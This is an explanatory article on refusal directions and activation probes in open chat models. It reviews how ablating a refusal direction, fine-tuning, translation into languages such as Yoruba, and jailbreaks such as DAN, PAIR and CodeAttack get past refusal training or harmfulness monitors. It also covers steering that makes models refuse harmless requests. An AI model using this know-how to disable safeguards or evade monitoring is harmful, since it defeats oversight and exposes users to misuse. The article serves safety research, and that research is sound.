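# Does a Language Model's Refusal Representation Shift with Context, Language and Persona?

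## What is a refusal representation, and what would count as a shift?

A refusal representation is a pattern in a chat model's internal activity that accompanies, and helps to cause, its refusal of a request. Chat models are large language models (programs that generate text piece by piece) that developers have trained further to hold a conversation. Part of this training teaches the model to decline harmful requests, such as a request for a phishing email, while still answering ordinary questions. Researchers can inspect the numbers that a model computes between the request and the reply. In many open models, fairly simple measurements of these numbers separate harmful requests from harmless ones before the first word of the answer appears.

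Developers can use these measurements to monitor for misuse. Refusal training alone is not robust enough to stop it, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a case study for developers of large commercial models. A monitor that works on the model's internal numbers needs little extra compute, because the model has already computed them. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) says a monitor needs a high catch rate and a low rate of false alarms, since a service that blocks too many conversations becomes unusable. A developer might build such a monitor on short English requests, but users may also write in Korean, set the request inside a play or make it after forty messages. The monitor helps in those cases only if its measurement still means the same thing.

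### Activations, layers and token positions

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters, uses 4,096 numbers per token. The vectors then pass through the model's 32 layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream. The vector at a given token after a given layer is called an activation. A 20-token prompt produces 640 activations in Llama-3.1-8B, so a claim about how the model represents something is incomplete unless it specifies the layer and token.

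The choice of token matters because the vector at each token can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones. The last token of the user's request is therefore the earliest place where an activation can reflect the whole request. The chat template, the fixed layout that chat models expect for their input, then adds a few tokens that close the user's turn and open the assistant's. Researchers usually measure harmfulness at the request position, which consists of the request's tokens, or often only the last one. They usually measure refusal at the response-start position, which consists of the template tokens between the request and the first word of the answer.

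### The refusal direction

A direction is a fixed vector in the space of activations. The dot product of an activation and a direction of length one is a single number that measures how far the activation extends along that direction. It is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries.

Work on refusal started with *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which examined 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found a single direction whose removal stopped the model from refusing harmful requests and whose addition made it refuse harmless ones. The direction is different for each model.

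The recipe is short. The team ran each model on a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones and recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, for most models at the very last token. For each layer they averaged the activations over each set and subtracted one average from the other:

r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

This is the difference-in-means vector. Each layer supplies a candidate, and the team kept the one that best suppressed refusal on a separate set of harmful instructions. They chose it for its effect on behaviour, not for how accurately it separated the two sets.

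Removing a direction goes by the name of ablation. Write r̂ for the vector r scaled to length one, and h for an activation. Ablation replaces h with

h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂

The dot product measures how far h extends along the direction, and the formula subtracts that component and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Arditi and colleagues did this at every layer and every token so that no later layer could reintroduce the direction. Adding the direction uses a simpler formula, h′ = h + r, applied at every token but only at the layer the direction came from. Researchers call this kind of addition "steering".

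*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* reports the ablation test on 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. Without ablation, the chat models refused nearly all of them. With the direction ablated, they refused less often and gave unsafe answers. The opposite test added the direction while the models responded to 128 harmless instructions, and this caused them to refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, declined to list five books about machine learning, saying that doing so would be unethical.

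The same team described the limits of their work in a preview post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*. They had tried to trace the circuit behind refusal neuron by neuron, but got only a rough outline. They did not know how the model computes the direction from the text of a harmful request, and they did not claim to know what the direction represents. They called it the "refusal direction" for convenience, but it might be closer to "harm" or "danger". Later work supports some of that caution. Models carry separate signals for harmfulness and refusal, and refusal has several components, as Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*.

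Ablation sets an activation's component along r̂ to zero, which amounts to "no refusal" only if harmless prompts already sit near zero. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, pointed out that nothing guarantees this, because typical activations can lie far from the origin. With plain ablation, one recurrent model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produced gibberish. When they instead set the component to its average for harmless prompts, the same model wrote coherent text. A score along the refusal direction is therefore meaningful only relative to where harmless prompts lie, and a change of context may move that reference point.

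### Probes and AUROC

A direction can also serve for reading alone, with no interference in the model. A probe is a small classifier trained on activations. The common linear kind, as Tsatsos (2026) describes it in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, computes a score

s = w · h + b

from a vector of weights w and a constant b. If the score exceeds a threshold, the monitor flags the prompt. The weights can be the difference-in-means vector itself, or a training procedure such as logistic regression can find them. Either way the probe responds only to the part of the activation that lies along w. Anything that happens at right angles to w leaves the score as it was.

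Two measures describe how well the probe works without requiring a threshold. Separation is the distance between the average harmful score and the average harmless score, in units of the spread within each group. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, AUROC = Φ(d/√2), where d is the separation and Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so subtracting 100 from every score would leave it unchanged, even though a monitor with a fixed threshold would stop flagging anything.

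### Four changes that look alike from outside

A probe might give harmful prompts an average score of 4 and harmless prompts an average of 0, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the developer sets the threshold at 2, the probe misses the 2.3% of harmful prompts that score more than two standard deviations below their average, and it falsely flags 2.3% of harmless prompts. The table shows the outcome when the same requests appear in a new context, for four different changes inside the model.

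| Change | Average score, harmful / harmless | Harmful prompts missed | False alarms | AUROC | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 / 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 0.998 | None needed |
| Constant shift of −2 | 2 / −2 | 50% | under 0.01% | 0.998 | New threshold |
| Separation halved | 2 / 0 | 50% | 2.3% | 0.921 | Only partial |
| Rotation by 60° | 2 / 0 | 50% | 2.3% | 0.921 | Refit the direction |
| Decoupling | 4 / 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 0.998 | None within the probe |

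A constant shift moves every score by the same amount. The two groups stay as far apart as before, but half of the harmful prompts now fall below the old threshold. Moving the threshold to 0 brings the miss rate back to 2.3%. An upward shift would instead cause many false alarms. System prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation, may have a somewhat similar effect. The preview post cites a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues in which system prompts shifted the activations and changed how readily the model refused, while harmful and harmless requests stayed about as separable as before. The effect on a given probe's scores depends on how much of the shift in activations lies along w.

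When the separation itself shrinks, changing the threshold can't fully restore accuracy. If harmful prompts average 2 and harmless ones average 0, the best threshold is 1, which still misses about 16% of harmful prompts and flags about 16% of harmless ones. The information needed to tell these prompts apart is missing, at least at this layer and token, so a monitor would have to use another layer or token.

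In a rotation, the groups remain far apart, but along a different line. If the line turns by an angle θ and the groups are round clouds, the old probe keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation (Tsatsos gives the derivation). The cosine of 60° is one half, so a 60° rotation produces the same row of numbers as a halved separation. Distinguishing the two cases requires collecting labelled prompts in the new context and fitting a new probe there, which recovers the full separation of 4 after a rotation but not after a real loss. Smaller rotations do less harm, though more than AUROC suggests. In this example, a 30° rotation lowers AUROC only from 0.998 to 0.993 but triples the misses, from 2.3% to about 7%.

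In decoupling, the probe still detects the harm signal as well as before, but the signal no longer drives the model's behavior, and the model complies. This is the least troubling of the four changes for a monitor, which can still block the request, but the worst for anyone who relies on the model's own refusals. In an early case from 2023, described in the preview post, Zou and colleagues found directions in Vicuna 13B, an open chat model, that classified requests as harmful or harmless with high accuracy. When they appended text designed to break the model's safety training, the accuracy stayed high but the refusal rate fell. The harm signal can also be only weakly tied to refusal from the start. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, built harmfulness scores from the attention patterns of five open models and reached AUROCs between 0.957 and 0.982. Yet one of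 the five, Mistral, complied with 68% of the plain harmful requests in a different test set.

Real data usually mix these changes. Luo and colleagues trained their score on one collection of prompts and applied it to WildJailbreak, a collection written in a different, adversarial style. AUROC fell from 0.985 to 0.850. F1, which combines misses and false alarms at a fixed threshold, fell much further, from 0.925 to 0.559. Recalibrating the score without labels from the new collection raised F1 to 0.667, close to the 0.678 that the best possible threshold would have given. So a good part of the loss behaved like a shift that a new threshold can correct. The rest came from weaker ranking and a different mix of harmful and harmless prompts, which also affects F1.

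### What counts as evidence of a shift

Studies of rotation usually report the cosine between two directions, one from each context. A cosine of 1 means the directions are identical, and 0 means they are at right angles. In a space of several thousand dimensions, two random directions have a cosine near 0, so a value of 0.5 indicates far more overlap than chance, even though it corresponds to the damaging 60° rotation in the example. A value below 1 doesn't necessarily mean that anything has changed, because two samples of prompts from the same context give slightly different averages. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), by Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, measured this variation by repeatedly extracting refusal directions from resampled prompts. The cosines stayed above 0.9 for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, but were only 0.7 to 0.8 in the early and middle layers of post-trained versions of Qwen3-8B.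 That is an angle of about 37° to 46° with no change of context, so a reported rotation of 40° in those layers would be hard to tell from noise.

A few very large entries in the residual stream can also dominate the cosine. In one model, Tsatsos got raw cosines from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts he averaged, but the values were steady once he divided each entry by its standard deviation.

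His main experiment is a useful check on how much a rotation matters. He trained probes for unsafe prompts on four base models and applied them, unchanged, to two successors of each, a chat model and a reasoning model. The model changes here rather than the context, but the geometry is the same. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts rotated by 17° to 35°, yet the probes' AUROC on the original test set changed by at most 0.03. On the reasoning models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the available separation, more than the 82% to 86% that the cosine rule predicts, probably because part of the rotation was at right angles to the probes' weights. Directions built from labels unrelated to safety rotated by similar amounts in the reasoning models, so the rotation was not specific to harm. Measuring the angle is therefore a poor substitute for running the old probe in the new setting and counting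 its errors.

A change of prompts can also look like a shift. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, a benchmark of short and deliberately tricky requests. The same threshold caught between 19% and 34% of the toxic prompts from a second benchmark, OR-Bench. The new prompts received lower scores even though the model, language and persona were the same. A study that compares English requests from one source with Korean requests from another would run into the same effect and might mistakenly attribute it to language. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that a claim about a direction is well defined only for a stated model, place in the model, definition of the concept and dataset. To attribute a change to context, an experiment has to hold those four constant and use the same requests in both settings.

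A test for a shift also has to change the harmless requests in the same way as the harmful ones. Luo and colleagues encoded prompts in schemes such as base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits. When they encoded only the harmful prompts, the harmfulness score still appeared to separate harmful from harmless, with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.89. When they encoded both groups, the AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.52, about chance level, because the score had been detecting the encoding rather than the harm.

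### Why control of behaviour does not validate a probe

Much of the evidence on refusal in new settings comes from interventions. A researcher takes a direction found on English prompts, ablates it while the model handles requests in another language, and sees the refusals disappear. This is good evidence that the model still uses the direction, but it does not show that a probe along the same direction would work in that language.

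The plainest reason is algebraic. Suppose the new context adds the same vector t to every activation. Both group averages move by t, so the difference between them stays the same:

(μ(harmful) + t) − (μ(harmless) + t) = r

A steering vector built from that difference is unaffected, but a probe's score becomes w · (h + t) + b, which is the old score plus w · t. If w · t is −2, this is the constant shift from the example, and half of the harmful prompts get past the probe. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) treat this difference as a general principle in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. Although both objects are stored as lists of a few thousand numbers, a steering vector is a displacement, so a shift common to all activations cancels out of it, whereas a probe has to absorb the shift in its constant b. If a developer has frozen b and the threshold, the probe's scores remain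 shifted.

Interventions are also imprecise tests for a shift. Ablation sets the extent along r̂ to zero for every prompt, whether harmful prompts started at 4 or at 2, so it can succeed even where the separation has halved. Successful addition is weak evidence that a direction is the right one. Joad and colleagues extracted 11 refusal directions from Gemma-2-9B using different kinds of prompt, including hate speech, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions too vague to answer. The cosines between the directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, yet steering along any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests in almost the same way. By the arithmetic above, a probe at a cosine of 0.5 to the right direction would miss half of the harmful prompts, but it might work as well as any other direction for steering. Ablation distinguished between directions better. With the safety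 direction removed, the model still refused about 30% to 50% of the requests that it declines for reasons other than safety. A successful ablation in a new context is therefore some evidence against a large rotation, but it provides no evidence about the threshold.

Even within one context, the best direction for reading may not be the best one for steering. For example, harmful and harmless prompts might differ by 4 along one coordinate, where each group has a standard deviation of 4, and by 1 along another, where the standard deviation is 0.25. The difference in means would point mostly along the first coordinate, but a good probe would rely on the second, where the gap is four standard deviations wide instead of one. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between the difference in means and the probe direction in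 three open chat models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, comparing steering effects at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference in means than the best direction for probing was. The concepts were truthfulness and sentiment, so the result applies to refusal only by analogy.

The difference in means is not always the better vector for steering. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studies models given two conflicting instructions, and its difference-in-means direction separated the cases best but steered badly. It scored 0.156 on the paper's measure of successful control, against a peak of 0.530 for an average of several probes. The two experiments' results differ on which method suits which purpose, but in both, how well a direction separated cases was a poor guide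 to how well it steered.

To show that a monitor still works in a new language or persona, researchers have to run the same probe, without retraining it or changing its threshold, on harmful and harmless requests in that setting and count the false positives and false negatives. AUROC in the new setting is weaker evidence because it stays the same when every score shifts by the same amount. A successful ablation or steering experiment shows that the model's behaviour still depends on the direction, but not that the monitor still works.

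## Is recognising harm the same signal as refusing?

Ordinary test prompts can't show whether a probe detects harm or refusal, because the model refuses the harmful requests and answers the harmless ones. The two differ when a model refuses a harmless request, or when a jailbreak (a prompt written to get past the safety training) gets it to answer a harmful one. A monitor that detects refusal would miss the jailbreak because the model is about to comply, though one that detects harm could still catch it.

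Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two signals in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They had noticed that models refused far fewer harmful requests without the template tokens that normally follow the request. The request itself was complete, so at least part of the decision to refuse seemed to form at those tokens. They therefore compared the last token of the request with the last token of the whole prompt.

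### The clustering test

Zhao and colleagues collected plain requests without jailbreaks and sorted them by whether they were harmful and whether the model refused. Activations from harmful requests that the model refused formed one reference cluster, and activations from harmless requests that it answered formed the other. The researchers then took the model's mistakes, which were the harmful requests it had answered and the harmless ones it had refused, and checked which cluster each was closer to.

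*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that, at the request position, harmful requests lay nearer to the harmful cluster even when the model answered them, and harmless requests lay nearer to the harmless cluster even when the model refused them. At the response-start position, each request lay nearer to the cluster that matched the model's behaviour. The paper also tested the other template tokens and a few tokens just before the end of the request. Only the last request token grouped both answered harmful requests and refused harmless requests by harm in every model.

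This rules out a single signal passing unchanged from one position to the other, but it doesn't prove that the later signal is refusal. The team noted that both positions might encode harm, with the model's assessment changing between them. A harmful request that the model answers would then cluster with harmless ones at the later position because the model wrongly encodes it as harmless there. Clustering can't distinguish this error from a separate refusal signal, so the team turned to interventions.

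### Steering and the reply inversion task

The harmfulness direction is the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless requests, measured at the request position. Zhao and colleagues found that its cosine with the refusal direction is only about 0.1 in Llama 2, an older chat model from Meta. When they added the harmfulness direction to the activations for harmless requests, the models refused those requests. The direction therefore affects behaviour and isn't just a by-product of reading harmful text. But adding the refusal direction also causes refusals, so this test doesn't distinguish the two directions.

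The reply inversion task can separate recognising harm from refusing, because it makes them lead to opposite answers. The prompt states what the user wants and asks whether this could cause harm. The model must answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise, so a harmful request calls for an agreeable word and a harmless one for a word of refusal. The worked examples use a cake and a bomb.

| The user wants to make | Change to the activations | Answer |
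|---|---|---|
| A cake | None | No |
| A cake | Harmfulness direction added | Certainly |
| A cake | Refusal direction added | No |
| A bomb | None | Certainly |
| A bomb | Harmfulness direction subtracted | No |
| A bomb | Refusal direction added | No |

Adding the harmfulness direction to the cake prompt changed the answer from "No", which a weaker push towards refusing would not have done. Adding the refusal direction to the same prompt did not produce "Certainly", as it would have if that direction carried the judgement of harm. In the last row, with the refusal direction added, the model in effect answers that making a bomb could not cause harm. A push towards negative words would explain that answer, but it's hard to see why a stronger danger signal would produce it.

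A reader of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* objected that "No" is an answer to the question, not a refusal to answer it, so the result might undermine the claim that this direction controls refusal. The authors replied that the direction is named for its function, which is to make the model produce words that express refusal, and that the meaning of those words depends on the context. Without the forced choice between two words, they expected the model to sometimes decline to answer and sometimes reply with something like "No". The refusal direction may therefore be closer to a tendency to begin the reply in a certain way than to a decision about the request.

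### A detector built on the harm signal

If the harm signal persists when the model complies, a monitor can use it. Zhao and colleagues built a detector called Latent Guard, which classifies a request by the cluster its activation falls into. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model that Meta trained to label unsafe text. On persuasion prompts that had jailbroken Qwen2, an open model from Alibaba, Latent Guard reached 75% accuracy and Llama Guard 3 reached 17.8%. All of these prompts were attacks, so Latent Guard still missed a quarter of them. Its lead was smaller on some other kinds of jailbreak, and Zhao and colleagues describe its overall performance as comparable to Llama Guard 3's or better. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) describes SIREN, a later detector that combines probes from many layers and outperforms open guard models while using 250 times fewer trainable parameters.

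Zhao and colleagues also tried to break the harmfulness signal by training. An attacker who has a model's weights can fine-tune it (train it a little further) on examples of compliance until it stops refusing. They found that this reversed the model's behaviour but barely changed the harmfulness signal, which is a decoupling in the sense used earlier.

Other researchers have found a similar split. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing without Acting*, propose that models have a "Recognition Axis" for harm and an "Execution Axis" for refusal. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, broke activations down into many small features and looked for the ones that cause refusal. Joad and colleagues summarise the result as separate sets of features for harm and for refusal.

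### Is refusal one direction?

The work of Arditi and colleagues showed that one direction is enough to control refusal, but it left open whether other directions would do as well. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for them with a gradient-based method, which adjusts a candidate direction step by step until it has the desired effect on refusal. They looked for whole regions in which every direction works. They call such a region a concept cone, and it consists of all the combinations

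r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₖbₖ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0,

where the vectors b₁ to bₖ are at right angles to one another. The λs can't be negative because a negative amount of a refusal direction would weaken refusal. With k = 2 the cone is a quarter of a plane. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* reports cones of up to five dimensions in every model tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

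Two directions in the same cone can both control refusal even if their cosine similarity is 0, which complicates comparisons between contexts. If the refusal direction extracted from Korean prompts were at 60° to the English one, the mechanism might differ between the two languages, or the two sets of prompts might have yielded different directions from the same cone.

Perpendicular directions don't necessarily reflect separate mechanisms either. Later layers compute with the whole activation, so removing one direction at layer 10 can change the activation's component along another at layer 20, even if the two were perpendicular. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore defined a stricter standard, representational independence, which accounts for these downstream effects, and found several refusal directions that meet it. The cosine of 0.1 between harmfulness and refusal in Llama 2 would also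 be weak evidence of two mechanisms on its own, and most of the support comes from the reply inversion task.

### Different reasons for refusing

Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to danger. The eleven refusal directions that Joad and colleagues extracted include ones for incomplete questions, requests to transcribe audio and questions that treat the model as a person. Directions from different samples of the same category had cosine similarities above 0.95, so sampling noise doesn't explain the low similarities between categories.

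Steering along any of the eleven directions had a similar effect on how often the model refused, but some directions needed more strength than others. In Gemma-2-9B, adding the direction for help with crimes at strength 30 made the model refuse 98% of harmful requests and 66% of harmless ones. The direction for questions that treat the model as a person needed strength 60 to produce almost the same rates, 100% and 66%. The wording of the refusals also depended on the direction. Steered along the second of these directions, Gemma refused harmful requests by explaining that it was only an AI and couldn't do such things. Steered along the direction for incomplete questions, it mostly replied that it didn't understand. The other two models showed the same tendency less consistently.

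To explain the shared effect, the team used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of features. For each category, they ranked 16,384 features by how much more often they were active on harmful requests that the model refused than on harmless ones that it answered. Any two categories shared more than 700 of their top 1,000 features, compared with about 60 expected by chance. Most categories were compared against the same pool of harmless prompts, which probably inflates the overlap, but the natural interpretation is still that the categories share a core of refusal features. Each category also has some features of its own.

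In Gemma, ablating the direction from any single category stopped at most 14% of the refusals in a mixed test set. Ablating directions built from a mixture of all eleven categories stopped 46% on average over five random draws, and 74% in the best draw. But ablating a direction built from a single dataset, WildGuardMix, stopped 76% with one way of choosing the prompts and under 2% with another. The choice of prompts evidently matters at least as much as the mixture, which weakens the case for a shared core that only a mixture can isolate.

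Joad and colleagues also collected data that test whether the response-start position holds a single refusal signal. Suppose that harm adds a vector v to the activation there, and refusal adds a vector u, whatever the request. Then

- harmful and refused minus harmless and answered = v + u
- harmful and refused minus harmful and answered = u
- harmless and refused minus harmless and answered = u

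The last two differences should be parallel, but in Gemma-2-9B their cosine was about 0.28. The cosine between the last difference and the ordinary refusal direction was only about 0.10. At that angle, refusal would have to move the average refused harmless request more than five times the distance between the two reference clusters to carry it past their midpoint. This conflicts with the clustering result of Zhao and colleagues, who worked with other models. Refused harmless requests are also rare, so their direction is the least stable of the set, though not unstable enough to account for a cosine of 0.10. At least in Gemma, the standard "refusal direction" seems to capture a good deal about whether a request is harmful, and the model seems to represent refusing a harmless request differently from refusing a harmful one.

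### Features upstream of refusal

In *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* (2025), Daniel Lee, Eric Breck and Andy Arditi traced part of the route from a request's content to the refusal direction. They used a late activation's extent along that direction as a refusal score, and computed the score's gradient with respect to activations in early layers. The gradient shows which small change to the early activations would raise the score fastest. They then looked for interpretable features that matched the gradient. For a prompt about hugging, a feature for "sexual content" was the most influential.

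The upstream features therefore vary with the request, even where they feed into a common direction. In a comment on the post, Arditi noted that the reasons a model gave for refusing corresponded to the features the team had steered along, although models often rationalise their refusals after the fact. He also called the work, which began as a two-week project with hand-written prompts, very preliminary. Still, it suggests that context could alter refusal by affecting which upstream features become active, without changing the refusal direction itself.

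The harm signal probably has several parts too. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions varied more between categories of risk than refusal directions did. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025) describes harmfulness in Llama-3.1-8B as a subspace spanned by many narrower concepts, with one dominant direction. Steering along that direction nearly eliminated harmful responses to a set of jailbreaks but made the model slightly less useful.

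### Where attacks fall on the two axes

If recognising harm and refusing are separate signals, each prompt has a value for each, and different attacks may lower different ones. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) plotted successful jailbreaks on these two axes, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They measured harm at the last token of the request and refusal on the template tokens after it. They then built corresponding harm and refusal directions from the first 32 tokens of the answer, to see what happens once the model starts to comply.

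The three attacks work differently. DAN, short for "do anything now", tells the model to adopt a persona without restrictions. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request until the target model complies. CodeAttack disguises the request as a programming task. The table shows the results at layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Prompts | Harm signal before the answer | Refusal signal before the answer | Both signals during the answer |
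|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | High | High | High |
| DAN | High | Low | High |
| PAIR | Low | High | High |
| CodeAttack | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Harmless | Low | Low | Low |

DAN fits the account of Zhao and colleagues, in which a jailbreak suppresses the refusal signal and leaves the harm signal in place. (Other experiments have measured both positions for role-play in general and for long conversations.) PAIR doesn't fit, because its harm signal was lower than that of harmless prompts and its refusal signal was active, yet the model complied. *HARC* states that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction, but its own PAIR result contradicts this. A high reading along the refusal direction evidently doesn't guarantee a refusal.

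The return of both signals during the answer suggests that the model detects harmful content as it writes it. The measurement somewhat overstates the signals, because Chua and colleagues measured each class of attack at the token where its signal peaked. In Llama-3.1-8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions were most similar around layer 12 and diverged in the late layers, roughly 20 to 28, so a probe at layer 12 would pick up a mix of the two.

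The team then fine-tuned the models so that harmful requests activated both directions together, before and during the answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, PAIR's success rate fell from 47% to 6%, but CodeAttack's fell only from 35% to 29%. The two-axis picture predicts this difference, because the training links refusal to the harm signal, and CodeAttack prompts produced almost no such signal. An attacker with access to the weights could also undo this link with only about 160 harmful training examples, whereas the harm signal itself survived the fine-tuning attack that Zhao and colleagues tried.

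### Danger, or topic and form?

All of these directions come from comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones, and the two sets usually differ in more than harmfulness. Chua and colleagues took their harmful prompts from AdvBench, a collection of blunt commands, and their harmless ones from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary chat messages. A direction between the two sets' averages could partly measure how much a prompt resembles an AdvBench command.

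*False Sense of Security* (2025) tested the extent of this problem with probes trained on Gemma-3-4B, which detected malicious prompts from four benchmarks with about 99% accuracy. On cleaned versions of the same prompts, which kept the form of the request but removed the harm, accuracy fell to between 8% and 25% because the probes still flagged them as malicious. The probes had learned typical instruction patterns and trigger words. The post *harmfulness directions in olmo* reports similar evidence from Olmo, an open model with published training checkpoints. Harmfulness probes reached an AUROC of about 0.9 near the start of training, when the model had learned almost nothing, so they could only have been using the words themselves.

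This weakens some of the evidence above more than the rest. If the harm signal tracks topic, its survival under fine-tuning is easy to explain, since fine-tuning doesn't change what a request is about. CodeAttack's low harm score might only mean that a programming task looks nothing like an AdvBench command. Chua and colleagues suggest including such attacks when extracting the directions. In the clustering test, harmful requests that the model answered could lie near the other harmful ones because they use similar words.

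The evidence for a separation between the two positions is stronger. The text of the request is the same at both, so topic and form can't explain why the grouping reverses. Refused harmless requests are also evidence against a pure word detector, if the model refused them because they sounded dangerous. Such a detector would have put them in the harmful cluster at the request position, but they lay nearer to the harmless one. The reply inversion task is the best evidence that the direction is related to harm, because adding the direction changed the model's answer to a direct question about harm.

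A direction can steer a model as intended and still be an unreliable measure of harm. Suppose it is the sum of two components of equal length at right angles, one for harm and one for the form of the request. Adding the direction to an activation adds the full harm component, so steering works. Used as a probe, the direction gives a score of 2 (in suitable units) to a harmful command in a familiar form. It gives a score of 1 to both a harmless command in that form and a harmful request in an unfamiliar form, so no threshold can separate those two. A new language or a role-play mainly changes the form of a request, so a lower score there may have little to do with how the model represents harm.

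### What a probe reads at each position

A probe at the last token of the request mostly detects whether the request resembles the harmful prompts the probe was trained on, in content and to some degree in form. Its output doesn't depend on whether the model will comply. Based on the layer-27 measurements, it would flag DAN and miss PAIR and CodeAttack.

A probe on the template tokens picks up a signal closer to the model's coming reply, mixed with a harm signal in proportions that vary by model and layer. It would flag PAIR jailbreaks but miss DAN ones. It might also respond to refusals unrelated to safety, though probably only weakly. In Gemma, the direction for requests beyond the model's abilities had a cosine of 0.30 with the main safety direction, so a shift along it would raise the safety score only 30% as much as an equal shift along the safety direction. In models that write out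 their reasoning before answering, the template tokens come too early to determine whether the model will refuse, because *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* found that the reasoning itself influences refusal.

Flagging a prompt when either probe responds would catch DAN and PAIR but not CodeAttack. For CodeAttack, the first usable signal is only moderately strong and appears in the answer, after the model has begun to comply. A monitor can still cut the reply short at that point.

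## Does the refusal direction hold across languages?

Translating a request changes nearly all of its tokens but, if the translation is good, keeps its meaning, so it can test whether the refusal direction depends on English wording. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran this test in 14 languages in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. They used Google Translate to translate Arditi and colleagues' English prompts into German, Dutch, French, Spanish, Italian, Polish, Russian, Arabic, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Thai and Yoruba. The harmful prompts come from AdvBench and two similar collections, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. The dataset, PolyRefuse, has 572 harmful test prompts in each language.

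Translating harmful prompts into some languages was enough to get past the safety training. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that three chat models complied with in six of the languages. Wang and colleagues translated the replies back into English and used WildGuard, a separate moderation model, to label each one as refusal or compliance.

| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
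|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| German | 3.5 | 13.5 | 1.4 |
| Chinese | 11.9 | 14.9 | 3.1 |
| Thai | 10.0 | 21.0 | 4.5 |
| Korean | 29.2 | 23.4 | 7.9 |
| Yoruba | 82.9 | 74.0 | 56.6 |

The team calls a language safety-aligned if the model reliably refuses harmful requests in it. They apply the term loosely, counting Thai as safety-aligned even though Qwen complied with 21% of the harmful Thai prompts. Yoruba is clearly not safety-aligned for Llama or Qwen.

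### Ablation and addition in 14 languages

Wang and colleagues extracted a direction from each source language with the difference-in-means recipe, using 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. Before that, they discarded the harmful prompts that the model was unlikely to refuse. They measured this with a refusal score,

refusal score = log p − log(1 − p),

where p is the total probability, at the first token of the reply, of the openings that the model typically uses to refuse in that language ("Ich" in German, for example). The score is positive when those openings take up more than half of the probability.

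Ablating the English direction raised compliance with harmful prompts in every language and model tested, including models from the Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. In Yoruba, Gemma-2-9B already complied with 57% of the prompts before ablation, and this rose to 87%. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, ablating any one of them raised compliance in the safety-aligned languages to around 90% or more.

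The team also added the English, German and Thai directions to the activations, but not the Chinese one. Compliance fell to near zero in most languages. The exception was Yoruba, where adding the English direction in Gemma reduced compliance only from 58% to 28%. Directions extracted from Yoruba prompts also transferred poorly to other languages, though somewhat better in Gemma, which refuses more often in Yoruba than the other two models do.

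Wang and colleagues attribute the transfer to refusal directions being roughly parallel across languages. They compared each language's refusal direction with the difference-in-means vectors of other languages and found high cosine similarities near the layer the direction came from (around layer 12 in Llama). A probe's scores could still shift a lot between languages, because adding the same vector to all of a language's activations doesn't change its difference-in-means vector.

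Discarding the unrefused prompts probably contributed to this result. Each direction describes how the model represents the harmful requests it refuses in that language. The model refuses nearly all harmful requests in German but only a minority in Yoruba, so the direction for a typical harmful Yoruba request could be different.

### How refusal can fail along a shared direction

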